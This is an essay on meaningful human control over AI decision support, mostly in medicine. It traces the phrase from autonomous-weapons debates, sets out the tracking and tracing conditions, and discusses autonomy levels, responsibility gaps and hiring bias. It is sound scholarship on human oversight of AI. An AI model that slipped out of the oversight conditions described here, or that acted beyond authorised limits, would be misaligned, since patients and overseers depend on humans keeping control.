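# Meaningful human control over AI decision support in high-stakes decisions

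## What decision support is and why a human in the loop is not enough

Meaningful human control is the idea that people who act through automated systems should control those systems in a way that keeps the people responsible for what happens. Campaigners first used the phrase about weapons. Writers on medical ethics now apply it to decision support systems, which are software that gives a prediction or recommendation to the person who formally makes a decision. The problem of keeping this control arises wherever such software is used, but most of the literature concerns medicine.

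Suppose a seventy-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia, and a program reads his record and puts his chance of a blood clot at 20%. This is a prediction, an estimate of a fact or an outcome. Doctors can check such estimates across many patients. If the program is accurate, about twenty in every hundred untreated patients with that score will go on to have a clot. The program may then recommend an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely and bleeding more likely. Suppose the drug would cut the risk of a clot to 10% and bring a 4% risk of a serious bleed. Among a hundred such patients, it would prevent ten clots and cause four bleeds. Someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot should favour the drug (ten against eight), but someone who thinks it is three times as bad should not (ten against twelve), even though both accept the same prediction. Every recommendation depends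 on such a weighing of benefits and harms, even if nobody wrote it down. The decision is the final step, in which the doctor prescribes the drug or does not, and the patient agrees or refuses. Other people can later ask them why.

Prediction and recommendation easily overlap in practice. Even a screen that only shows "high risk" in red, without giving advice, depends on a cut-off, and whoever chose it had to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one clot.

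### Where support turns into delegated action

Some newer software does more than inform or advise. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), proposed a scale of five levels. For the pneumonia patient they might run like this:

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the 20% estimate and the test results behind it |
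| A1 | Advisory decision support | Advises an anticoagulant |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription, which goes out once the doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Issues the prescription itself if the patient meets set criteria |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment over weeks and changes the plan as results come in |

At A2 the software starts to prepare orders that are ready to carry out, so Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of the particular case before anything goes out. Up to this level, a person still formally makes each decision and the software counts as decision support. From A3 on, people have delegated the action and no longer authorise each case. A level belongs to a task and an action within a workflow, so the same program could be at A1 for anticoagulants and at A3 for appointment reminders.

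Decision support and delegation can be just one level apart on Sheridan's older ten-level scale. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes level 5 as the machine acting once the user approves, and level 6 as the machine giving the user a set time to veto before it acts. If a colleague calls the doctor away for ten minutes, a prescription waits at level 5 but may go through at level 6. By Liu and Liu's test, the veto window would seem to count as delegation, since nobody authorised that particular prescription.

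Most clinical systems have not gone that far. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, people still substantially supervise current deployments, and Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, found relatively little prospective evaluation of more autonomous systems in routine care. But there is pressure to give systems more autonomy. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, proposed letting software act alone for a defined subset of patients and support clinicians with others, which could save clinicians review time. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, and leave later studies to test whether different assessors would assign the same system to the same level.

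The levels record who authorises an action but not how carefully they do it. A doctor who signs forty prepared prescriptions at the end of a shift without reading them is still formally working at A2, which is why Liu and Liu add controls meant to make the review effective. Arms control specialists had been arguing for years about whether this kind of approval counts as control.

### Where the phrase came from

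In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence said in a doctrine note that a drone which reports targets to a supervisor was "only a small technical step" from one which fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the controlling system correctly applied the laws of war. Ministers later assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements and questioned the value of the assurance. A human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so if that were enough, every weapon would count as being under human control.

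Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It wanted the operator and the planners to have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, a person to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the outcome. It also objected that the ministry had treated proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, as a difficult problem that artificial intelligence might one day solve. Article 36 replied that nobody can decide whether the harm is excessive without making a moral judgement. The anticoagulant decision also involves estimating harm, weighing it and acting, on a smaller scale.

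The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) preferred it to a human "in the loop", because "control" is more precise than "loop" and "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of the control. It was still unclear whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions or each single attack. Horowitz and Scharre warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that without a definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude".

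The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that humans, rather than computers and their algorithms, should ultimately remain in control of the relevant decisions and so be morally responsible for them. They credit this principle to Article 36, and medical writers now quote their wording. They also complained that neither policymakers nor engineers had a theory detailed enough to yield regulations or designs. UNIDIR had been less concerned about the lack of detail, pointing out that treaties on the laws of war do not define "unnecessary suffering" either. That is a fair reply for a treaty, whose parties can work out the meaning over decades, but it is not much use to a hospital that has to configure its software now.

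Diplomats have still not settled the matter. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers in November 2026 kept the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons from opening treaty negotiations. The parties instead gave their expert group two more years to draft an instrument. The Red Cross repeated its call for "meaningful human control", but the expert group's draft, its *Rolling Text* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch told the group in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that how control is characterised matters more than what it is called. This seems right, because a state can accept the words and still dispute how much control they require. A United Nations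 transcript, for example, records Türkiye's understanding that the text's references to control do not require constant direct human control over a weapon.

Medical writers adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without making it less vague. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, collected 42 health-related publications that used it and sorted 168 passages by questions such as who exercises the control, when, and for what purpose. Depending on the question, between 103 and 161 of the passages contained no answer. Where writers did name someone in control, they named clinicians 25 times and patients 5 times. It is odd that patients were named so rarely, because individual preferences are fundamentally important in medicine, a difference from weapons that Hille and colleagues stress.

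### Why presence is not control

Horowitz and Scharre imagine a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. A human fires it, but human control over it is "far from meaningful". Article 36 (2015) likewise asked, in a briefing paper, for more than a person who presses a button when a computer gives the instruction. The doctor with forty unread prescriptions is in a similar position to the person in that room. But a doctor can read every prescription carefully and still lack control, for several reasons.

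The doctor may lack information. Roff and Moyes (2016) held in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that users need to understand the outcome they want, the technology and the context in which it will work. If the pneumonia patient had a stomach bleed last year in another hospital, and the program never received that record, a doctor who sees only "anticoagulant advised" cannot tell that the program gave its advice without it.

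A doctor may also know enough but have no real alternative to following the system. *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues) asks under what conditions clinicians can actually decline to use a system, or decide against its output, when expectations of it are high. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported limited legal, organisational and structural support for responding to uncertainty or errors. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that a doctor could spot a problem and have nowhere to take it.

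People also need enough time to intervene, and how much depends on the action. For Roff and Moyes, "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. For prescriptions, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* places human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions rather than in a nominal final review. Timing matters even more for machines that move patients' bodies. In their companion article on these machines, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), Liu and Liu argue that control belongs where intervention can still affect the outcome. A stop button is of little use if the nurse can reach it only after the robot has turned the patient over.

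Finally, a person with information, options and time may still be unable to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person's intentional acts can contribute substantially to an outcome even when that person lacks the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances or misjudges what the system can do. Experiments on how often people miss a system's errors are directly relevant to this problem.

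A standard for human control can demand too much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that catapult crews never had such awareness and that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. They also noted that at least thirty countries operate defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each target. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them while they run. If this counts as control, people need not approve every case, and a well-supervised A3 system could be under better control than an A2 system whose prescriptions nobody reads. The comparison with medicine is limited, however, because an incoming missile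 is easier to recognise than a patient who should be treated as an exception.

### Responsibility, and two words to keep apart

Much of the worry about control is about blame. Suppose the pneumonia patient takes the drug and bleeds badly. The doctor could not have known that the program handles patients like him poorly, the developers could not have foreseen his combination of illnesses, and the hospital followed the guidance it had. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody had the knowledge and control usually required to be held responsible for the harm. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an American Patriot air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots.

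A legislature can always make someone liable to pay, and some forms of liability require little more than a causal link. Criminal responsibility, however, typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that assigning it to a person who lacked them may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. A human in the loop can therefore be blamed for a system they did not control. In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework for dividing responsibility for clinical AI among the parties (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

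"Responsible" can mean several things here. A person is accountable for a decision if others may rightly blame or penalise them for it, or demand redress. They are answerable if others can ask them to explain and justify it. The decision is attributable to them if it reflects their own judgement or character. The doctor who signs unread prescriptions is answerable for each of them, although the choice of drug does not reflect the doctor's judgement.

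"Overrule" and "override" also have different meanings here. A person overrules a system by setting its output aside, while a prediction overrides a person when a rule, an institution or software makes the prediction prevail over that person's judgement. Medical writers often use "override" for what the person does, as *Toward Autonomous Clinics* does when it asks who "overrides the system", so the word can have opposite meanings in related papers.

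The pneumonia patient's case leaves three questions open. The first is whether the doctor's own mind must respond to the reasons for and against the drug, or whether it is enough that the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules does so, which is roughly what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by "tracking". The second is where those reasons come from. The doctor, the patient and the hospital may each weigh a clot against a bleed differently, and the software can apply only the weighing that somebody gave it. The third is when, if ever, the program's prediction may override the doctor's or the patient's, if it turns out to predict better than the doctor does, or better than the patient does about his own future.

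## The account of control as responsiveness to reasons

Much of the later work on meaningful human control builds on the account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. They drew on the philosophy of free will, where a central question is what control people need over their everyday actions to be morally responsible for them. They took one answer to that question and extended it to actions that people carry out through machines.

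Libertarians about free will hold that people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape the causes acting on them. If so, handing part of a decision to a machine may seem to end responsibility for it, because the machine has no such power. Free will sceptics hold that nobody is ever responsible for anything, which would make the search for responsible control pointless. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have causes, as long as the causes work in the right way. Hobbes and Hume thought it was enough that people acted on their own desires without being forced. But people with severe mental disorders may also act on their own desires without being responsible, so more recent compatibilists require a capacity for rational control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopted a theory of this recent kind, without claiming that it settles the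 debate about free will.

### Guidance control

In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* of their book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) develop the theory that people have "guidance control" of an action when it comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process actually produces the action, such as a doctor's deliberation about a drug.

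A person can have guidance control without having been able to do something else. As Fischer put it in *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999), people can control their behaviour without having control over it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has Frank Zappa playing the banjo for his own reasons, while a demon stands ready to make him play if he shows any sign of stopping. The demon never has to act, and Zappa seems to play of his own free will even though he could not have stopped. To find out whether he was responding to reasons, we have to leave out the demon and ask what Zappa's own deliberation would have led to if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to pick up a guitar instead. This is why Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism and not the person in the full situation. A doctor would be in Zappa's position if she weighed the case and chose an anticoagulant, unaware that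 the ordering software would have rejected any other choice.

The mechanism must be "moderately" responsive to reasons, and Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out two conditions for this in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. First, the mechanism must be regularly receptive. There must be possible situations in which the person, using the same mechanism, recognises a sufficient reason to act otherwise. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. Second, the mechanism must be weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible situation the person recognises such a reason and acts on it. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 and would have recognised that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. This person is somewhat receptive to reasons, but the pattern makes no sense, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the person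 is not responsible for buying the ticket.

The requirement explains why we excuse some people for what they do. A powerful drug, a brain lesion, a phobia or a coercive threat can bypass a person's deliberation or stop it from responding to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see clearly that they ought to go into the street to help an injured person and still find it extremely hard to go.

Other excuses apply when the mechanism is not the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but through a way of deciding that someone else implanted. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require people to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them because of it, and they must base both beliefs appropriately on their evidence. People can take responsibility even for a very crude mechanism,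 so someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot use the coin toss as an excuse.

In reply, critics suggest that a manipulator could give someone a mechanism that responds properly to reasons, and ask how this differs from an ordinary life in a world where everything has causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set such disputes aside and treat guidance control as a promising starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". That is a little too quick, since they want control precisely because it makes people responsible. Still, most of what follows depends on the excusing cases, which are widely accepted.

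### From one mind to a system

Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven bring machines into the account by drawing on philosophers who argue that the mind extends into a person's tools and surroundings. If those philosophers are right, a program can be part of how a doctor decides. The mechanism behind the pneumonia patient's prescription then includes the program, the doctor, the screen between them, the pharmacist who checks the order and the hospital's rules. The two conditions now apply to this whole mechanism. Responsiveness to reasons becomes "tracking", and ownership becomes "tracing".

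A person who decides alone both recognises the reasons and responds to them. In a larger system, the software might respond to the patient's kidney function and the pharmacist to a harmful interaction between two drugs, while the doctor notices neither. The system as a whole can still respond to both, although critics object that the doctor does not grasp the reasons behind the decision.

### Tracking

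The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and go to make coffee. While you are away, rain stops play and the BBC switches to last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, turn off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he wins. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

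Nozick therefore asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply his test to any method M that a person uses to find out whether some fact P holds:

- If P were false, and the person used M to find out, M would not indicate that P is true.
- If P were true, and the person used M to find out, M would indicate that P is true.

These conditionals also cover cases that have not come up, so a run of correct answers is not enough to establish them. They do not rule out probabilistic software, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose, and the answer may depend on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a care robot should be more responsive to a user's distress than a robot in a shop.

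A system under meaningful human control must track both the relevant facts in the world and human moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Formally, the system must be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software stand between a person and the final effect. A system that fails this condition may still be efficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug, whose mind causes the behaviour without rationally controlling it.

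Their best-known illustration is a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gives good results only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to label both correctly across a great variety of backgrounds.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty hand-picked images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On sixty further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world,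 but only three did after seeing which parts of each image had produced the prediction. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, and the students could already see two mistakes, but the experiment shows that even trained people may trust a system that is tracking the wrong thing.

Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that this can happen without anyone planning it. A classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0% on the usual test data, partly by using header information and authors' names, but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. Choosing a classifier by test accuracy would have meant rejecting a better version, trained without many of those cues, which scored lower on the usual test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

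The same thing could happen to the program that estimates the risk of a blood clot. Suppose it learned from records in which every patient on ward 7 was bedridden, which makes clots more likely, and it now estimates a 20% risk for everyone on that ward. For years, about twenty in every hundred untreated patients there develop a clot, so the program passes every audit. Then the other wards fill up, and a man who walks the corridors all day gets a bed on ward 7. His real risk is 5%, but the program still shows 20% because it responds to the ward, not to whether the patient can walk. Among a hundred patients like him, the anticoagulant would again halve the number of clots, preventing two or three, but it would still cause four bleeds, so even someone who thinks a bleed is no worse than a clot should refuse the drug.

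That is a failure to track a fact, but a system can also get every fact right and fail to track a reason. Suppose a bedridden patient's risk really is 20%, and the program recommends the drug because its designers treated a bleed as twice as bad as a clot. This patient watched his brother die of a brain haemorrhage and thinks a bleed is three times as bad. By his weighting, the drug does more harm than good, so if his view is among the reasons that count, the recommendation should change but the prediction should not. The software need not make that change, because the whole system includes the doctor, who can ask for the patient's view and cancel the drug. The system fails to track his reason if the doctor signs prescriptions without reading them.

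Doctors can have relevant reasons of their own that a program misses. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary decision support systems. One said that the system shows only one road, while doctor and patient both benefit from the road the doctor knows best. A surgeon's experience with one technique is a good reason to prefer it, and a system that recommends whichever technique does best on average would not respond to that reason. The physicians had little experience with real systems of this kind, so the interviews show what such a system could miss but not how often it would do so.

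How many reasons may a system miss before it stops tracking them? Todd and Tognazzini raise a similar problem for Fischer and Ravizza with the example of Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise yours. His deliberation is responsive enough to meet the conditions for guidance control, yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible, because he could not see the one reason that mattered. One repair they consider is to require that people can recognise the reason actually present in their situation. A program that never received the record of a patient's earlier bleed fails in a similar way, however well it responds to everything else. The phrase "relevant in the circumstances" seems to deal with this, because it requires a response to the reasons that matter in the particular case, such as the earlier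 bleed, and not just general responsiveness.

A hospital can sometimes fix such a problem without improving the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a self-driving car that cannot handle cyclists safely could stay under control if it had a lane to itself. Similarly, a hospital could use the clot program only for patients whose full records it has.

### Tracing

People can be responsible for harm they could not control when it happened. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be in no state to respond to anything, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, we would trace it back to that person instead.

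Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with many people and intelligent machines. Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, which can steer it out of danger and coordinate with other aircraft nearby. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to the system, but can overrule it, for instance when the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously overruled theirs. Pilots have no time to study the system in an emergency, so they have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but did not, and who then finds that the system prevents the right manoeuvre, may be responsible for a resulting collision.

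Pilots cannot check everything, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of those people failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers have a duty not to make checking impossible or unreasonably hard. For the clot program, this would mean that doctors should find out before using it whether they can enter a patient's own view of bleeding and whether they can cancel an order already under way, and that the vendor should make both easy to find out.

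The formal condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements:

- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

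The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one requirement, so nobody meets both. The same could happen in a hospital. The vendor's engineers may know how heavily the clot program relies on the ward and expect doctors to allow for it, while the doctors accept responsibility for their prescriptions but believe that the program takes account of whether the patient can walk.

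Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are therefore sceptical that regulation alone can solve the problem. They agree with Roorda that a commander can control a weapon through good planning, without approving each attack as it happens, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would need to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including how well it could comply with the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time. A general who is ordered to assess all this may still be unable to do so. Tracing therefore also requires training. It aims both to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm and to identify afterwards who was responsible.

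The phrase "in a position to understand" is one weak point because, read generously, it could cover a doctor who has a 200-page manual and no time to open it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that commanders must have a sound understanding in practice, so they presumably intend something stricter, but how much stricter is unclear from the wording of the condition.

### What the account does not require

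The system may track the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the operator's, because the definition requires only that the reasons be human. An automated car should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. On this view, a hospital program that enforces a limit on opioid doses could be under meaningful human control even if the doctor using it dislikes the limit. Whose reasons should count is disputed. The software also does not need moral understanding, since it only has to respond in the right way.

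A system can also serve bad ends while under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count this as meaningful human control because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. A medical equivalent would be an insurer that knowingly tuned a program to refuse expensive treatment. Control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system.

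The example of the commander is hard to reconcile with the definition of tracking. If the "relevant" reasons are the ones that ought to count, the weapon fails to track them, since it does not respond to the need to protect civilians. If they are the reasons the commander actually has, a system could meet the condition by serving anyone's purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that "relevant" involves a moral judgement, and that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

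### Four properties for designers

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to provide that guidance in *Meaningful human control*. The group included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, among them van den Hoven. They proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have, and illustrated them with automated cars and the automated screening of job applicants.

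The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought to operate. People can use a hammer to injure someone, for example, but they ought to use it on nails. For the clot program, the domain might include adults on medical wards with complete records and exclude patients who have already refused anticoagulants. The software must then stay within these limits.

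The second property is that people and software have compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who is doing what. If a driver believes the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering, nobody is steering. A similar mismatch arises if the clot program labels any risk above 10% "high risk" and the doctor takes the label to mean above 30%.

The third concerns power. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from research on human–machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A doctor who is responsible for every prescription but cannot change the program's orders has too little authority. If the doctor may change the orders but has ten seconds for each, she has the authority but lacks the ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who merely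 approves an automated list of job candidates.

The last property is a link between what the software does and the people responsible for it. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design or use should be aware, when making it, that they are responsible for it. It should also be easy to find the human decisions that led to any outcome. If a patient bleeds, for example, the hospital should be able to find out who decided to treat a bleed as twice as bad as a clot. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they think nobody can check whether that condition is met without records of these decisions.

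The four properties make it easier to show that a system is not under meaningful human control than to show that it is. According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under such control, but having all four may not be enough. Each property comes in degrees, and the researchers offer no general measure of how much is sufficient.

Later work has made limited progress on measuring meaningful human control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a method for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert such control. Calvert finds that existing frameworks for cars and weapons are too specific to transfer easily, and offers a general one. Healthcare has only begun to adopt the concept. Some of the discussion there concerns surgical robots, which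 usually just follow the surgeon's hands, so it is fairly obvious who is in control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still describe meaningful human control as closer to a philosophy of control than to a theory people can directly apply.

The factual half of tracking is the easiest part to test. A hospital can change only the entry in a patient's record that says whether he can walk, and see whether the estimated risk changes. It could test the moral half similarly, by changing how much the patient minds a bleed and seeing whether the final decision changes. But this second test has to include the doctor as well as the software, and someone must first decide that the patient's view of bleeding is a reason that should change the outcome.

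## Whether a person must grasp the reasons behind the decision

A hospital could pass both of those tests even though the doctor who signs the prescription has no idea why the program advised the drug. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, because neither tracking nor tracing requires that particular doctor to understand the advice. Many writers on medicine and on explainable software want more. It helps to write out the argument one step at a time:

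1. Human control over a system is meaningful only if it makes someone responsible for what the system brings about.
2. People are responsible for a decision only if the process that produced it responds to the reasons for and against it.
3. When software supports a decision, the software is part of that process.

It follows that the whole process, software included, must track the reasons. It does not follow that any single person must understand them. That conclusion needs a further premise:

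4. To answer for a decision, a person must be able to give the reasons for it.

Premise 3 is more convincing for recommendations than for predictions. A doctor can treat a predicted 20% risk of a clot much like a thermometer reading, as one fact to weigh among others. A thermometer has to be accurate, but it doesn't have to respond to moral reasons. A doctor who follows advice to give the drug, however, also acts on the weighing of clots against bleeds built into that advice, whether she knows it or not, so the software makes part of the decision.

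### What the control is for

According to Premise 1, responsibility is the only purpose of control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted control to avoid unreasonable risks, preserve human responsibility, and give people somewhere to turn when things go wrong. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, cites Davidovic and Robbins among writers who find the phrase "meaningful human control" still vague and contested, at least in law. If control has several purposes, an arrangement can serve one and fail another. For example, a program with a very low error rate may keep risk down but leave a bereaved family with nobody to question.

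Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that responsibility gaps do not exist, and that the real problem is machines whose risks are morally unacceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give a short argument that there are no such gaps. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting but there is no human to blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself. They think people see gaps where there are none because people overlook that some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and that for others the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators.

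The argument works only against that definition. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, focus on cases where holding someone accountable is desirable but difficult or impossible. This involves no contradiction, because something can be desirable even if it is impossible. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposed dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

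Veluwenkamp and Hindriks worry instead about a control gap, which exists when the control that something actually has over its effects falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. In practice, the test is whether it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who is blinded by the sun may cause a terrible crash without having had a control gap, while a drunk driver has one even if he gets home safely. By this test, the clot program that judged patients by their ward arguably had a control gap throughout the years it passed its audits.

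Meaningful human control is one of four ways they list to close such gaps. The others are to make the machine a moral agent in its own right, to build in safety barriers, and to change the conditions in which it operates. For example, a hospital could cap the dose the program may recommend.

If the argument rested on risk instead of responsibility, the process would still have to track the reasons, because a program that ignores an earlier stomach bleed is dangerous. But a person would have to grasp those reasons only where that made patients safer. Whether a person must understand the reasons therefore depends largely on whether responsibility matters for its own sake.

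Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that someone should be responsible for the harm an AI system causes by comparing two victims. Berta suffers in a natural disaster, while April loses a job because of a biased hiring system. If nobody is to blame for what the system did, the two women are morally in the same position, which seems wrong because many people helped to build and use the system. The researchers add that people who expect blame for bad decisions have an incentive to take care. This second argument is about reducing risk, but the comparison with Berta is not, because even a very safe hospital seems to owe something to a patient it harms. Responsibility therefore seems to be one purpose of control, though Premise 1 is too strong if it makes responsibility the only purpose.

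### Reasons that hold for everyone

The excusing cases, such as phobias and potent drugs, support premise 2 well. Veluwenkamp's objection is about what the premise can achieve. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the objection and try to answer it in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it applies only to particular people. For example, a woman who has promised to drive a friend home has a reason to do so that a stranger lacks. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone. On many consequentialist theories, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because if something would make the world better, anyone has a reason to bring it about.

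Suppose the clot program responds to the fact that a bleed would harm the patient. If that fact is a reason for everyone, including the doctor, the pharmacist, the vendor's engineers and the hospital's director, then we cannot tell from the program's response which of them is responsible if the patient bleeds.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply that reasons apply to people through their roles. A professor has a duty to mentor certain students because she is their supervisor, even if the duty ultimately rests on reasons anyone would have. In the pneumonia case, everyone has a reason to prevent a bleed, but asking about earlier bleeds is the treating doctor's job, and disclosing which records the program reads is the vendor's. The researchers accept that their reply limits the account to cases where someone has such a role.

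Hospitals have plenty of well-defined roles, so the limit matters little there. But then the roles identify the responsible person, and tracking adds little. Two people may also share a duty, as when a doctor and a pharmacist both have to check for drug interactions. It seems simpler to give up the idea that tracking shows who is responsible and leave that to tracing, since a process can respond to all the right reasons without it being clear who is to blame. This doesn't affect Premise 2, which states only a necessary condition.

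### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues use several versions of a hiring case to argue that the person must have access to the system's reasons. Herbert, a human resources manager, is choosing someone for an important management job. In the simplest version, he rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, and he is plainly to blame. In the next version, the company uses a fully automated system, which ranks April last. Even if her race and gender decided the ranking, no person excluded her. The developers may have been unable to foresee the result, and their system may even be the least biased one possible.

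The researchers therefore put Herbert back in the loop. The system now merely recommends rejecting April, and he follows its advice. The recommendation comes from a bias against Black women, but the system is accredited and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know he is discriminating against her. Baum, Mantel and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution.

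If an explanation listed April's university, hobbies and postcode as the decisive factors, Herbert might suspect that they were proxies for her race, and he could check how the system rated similar candidates.

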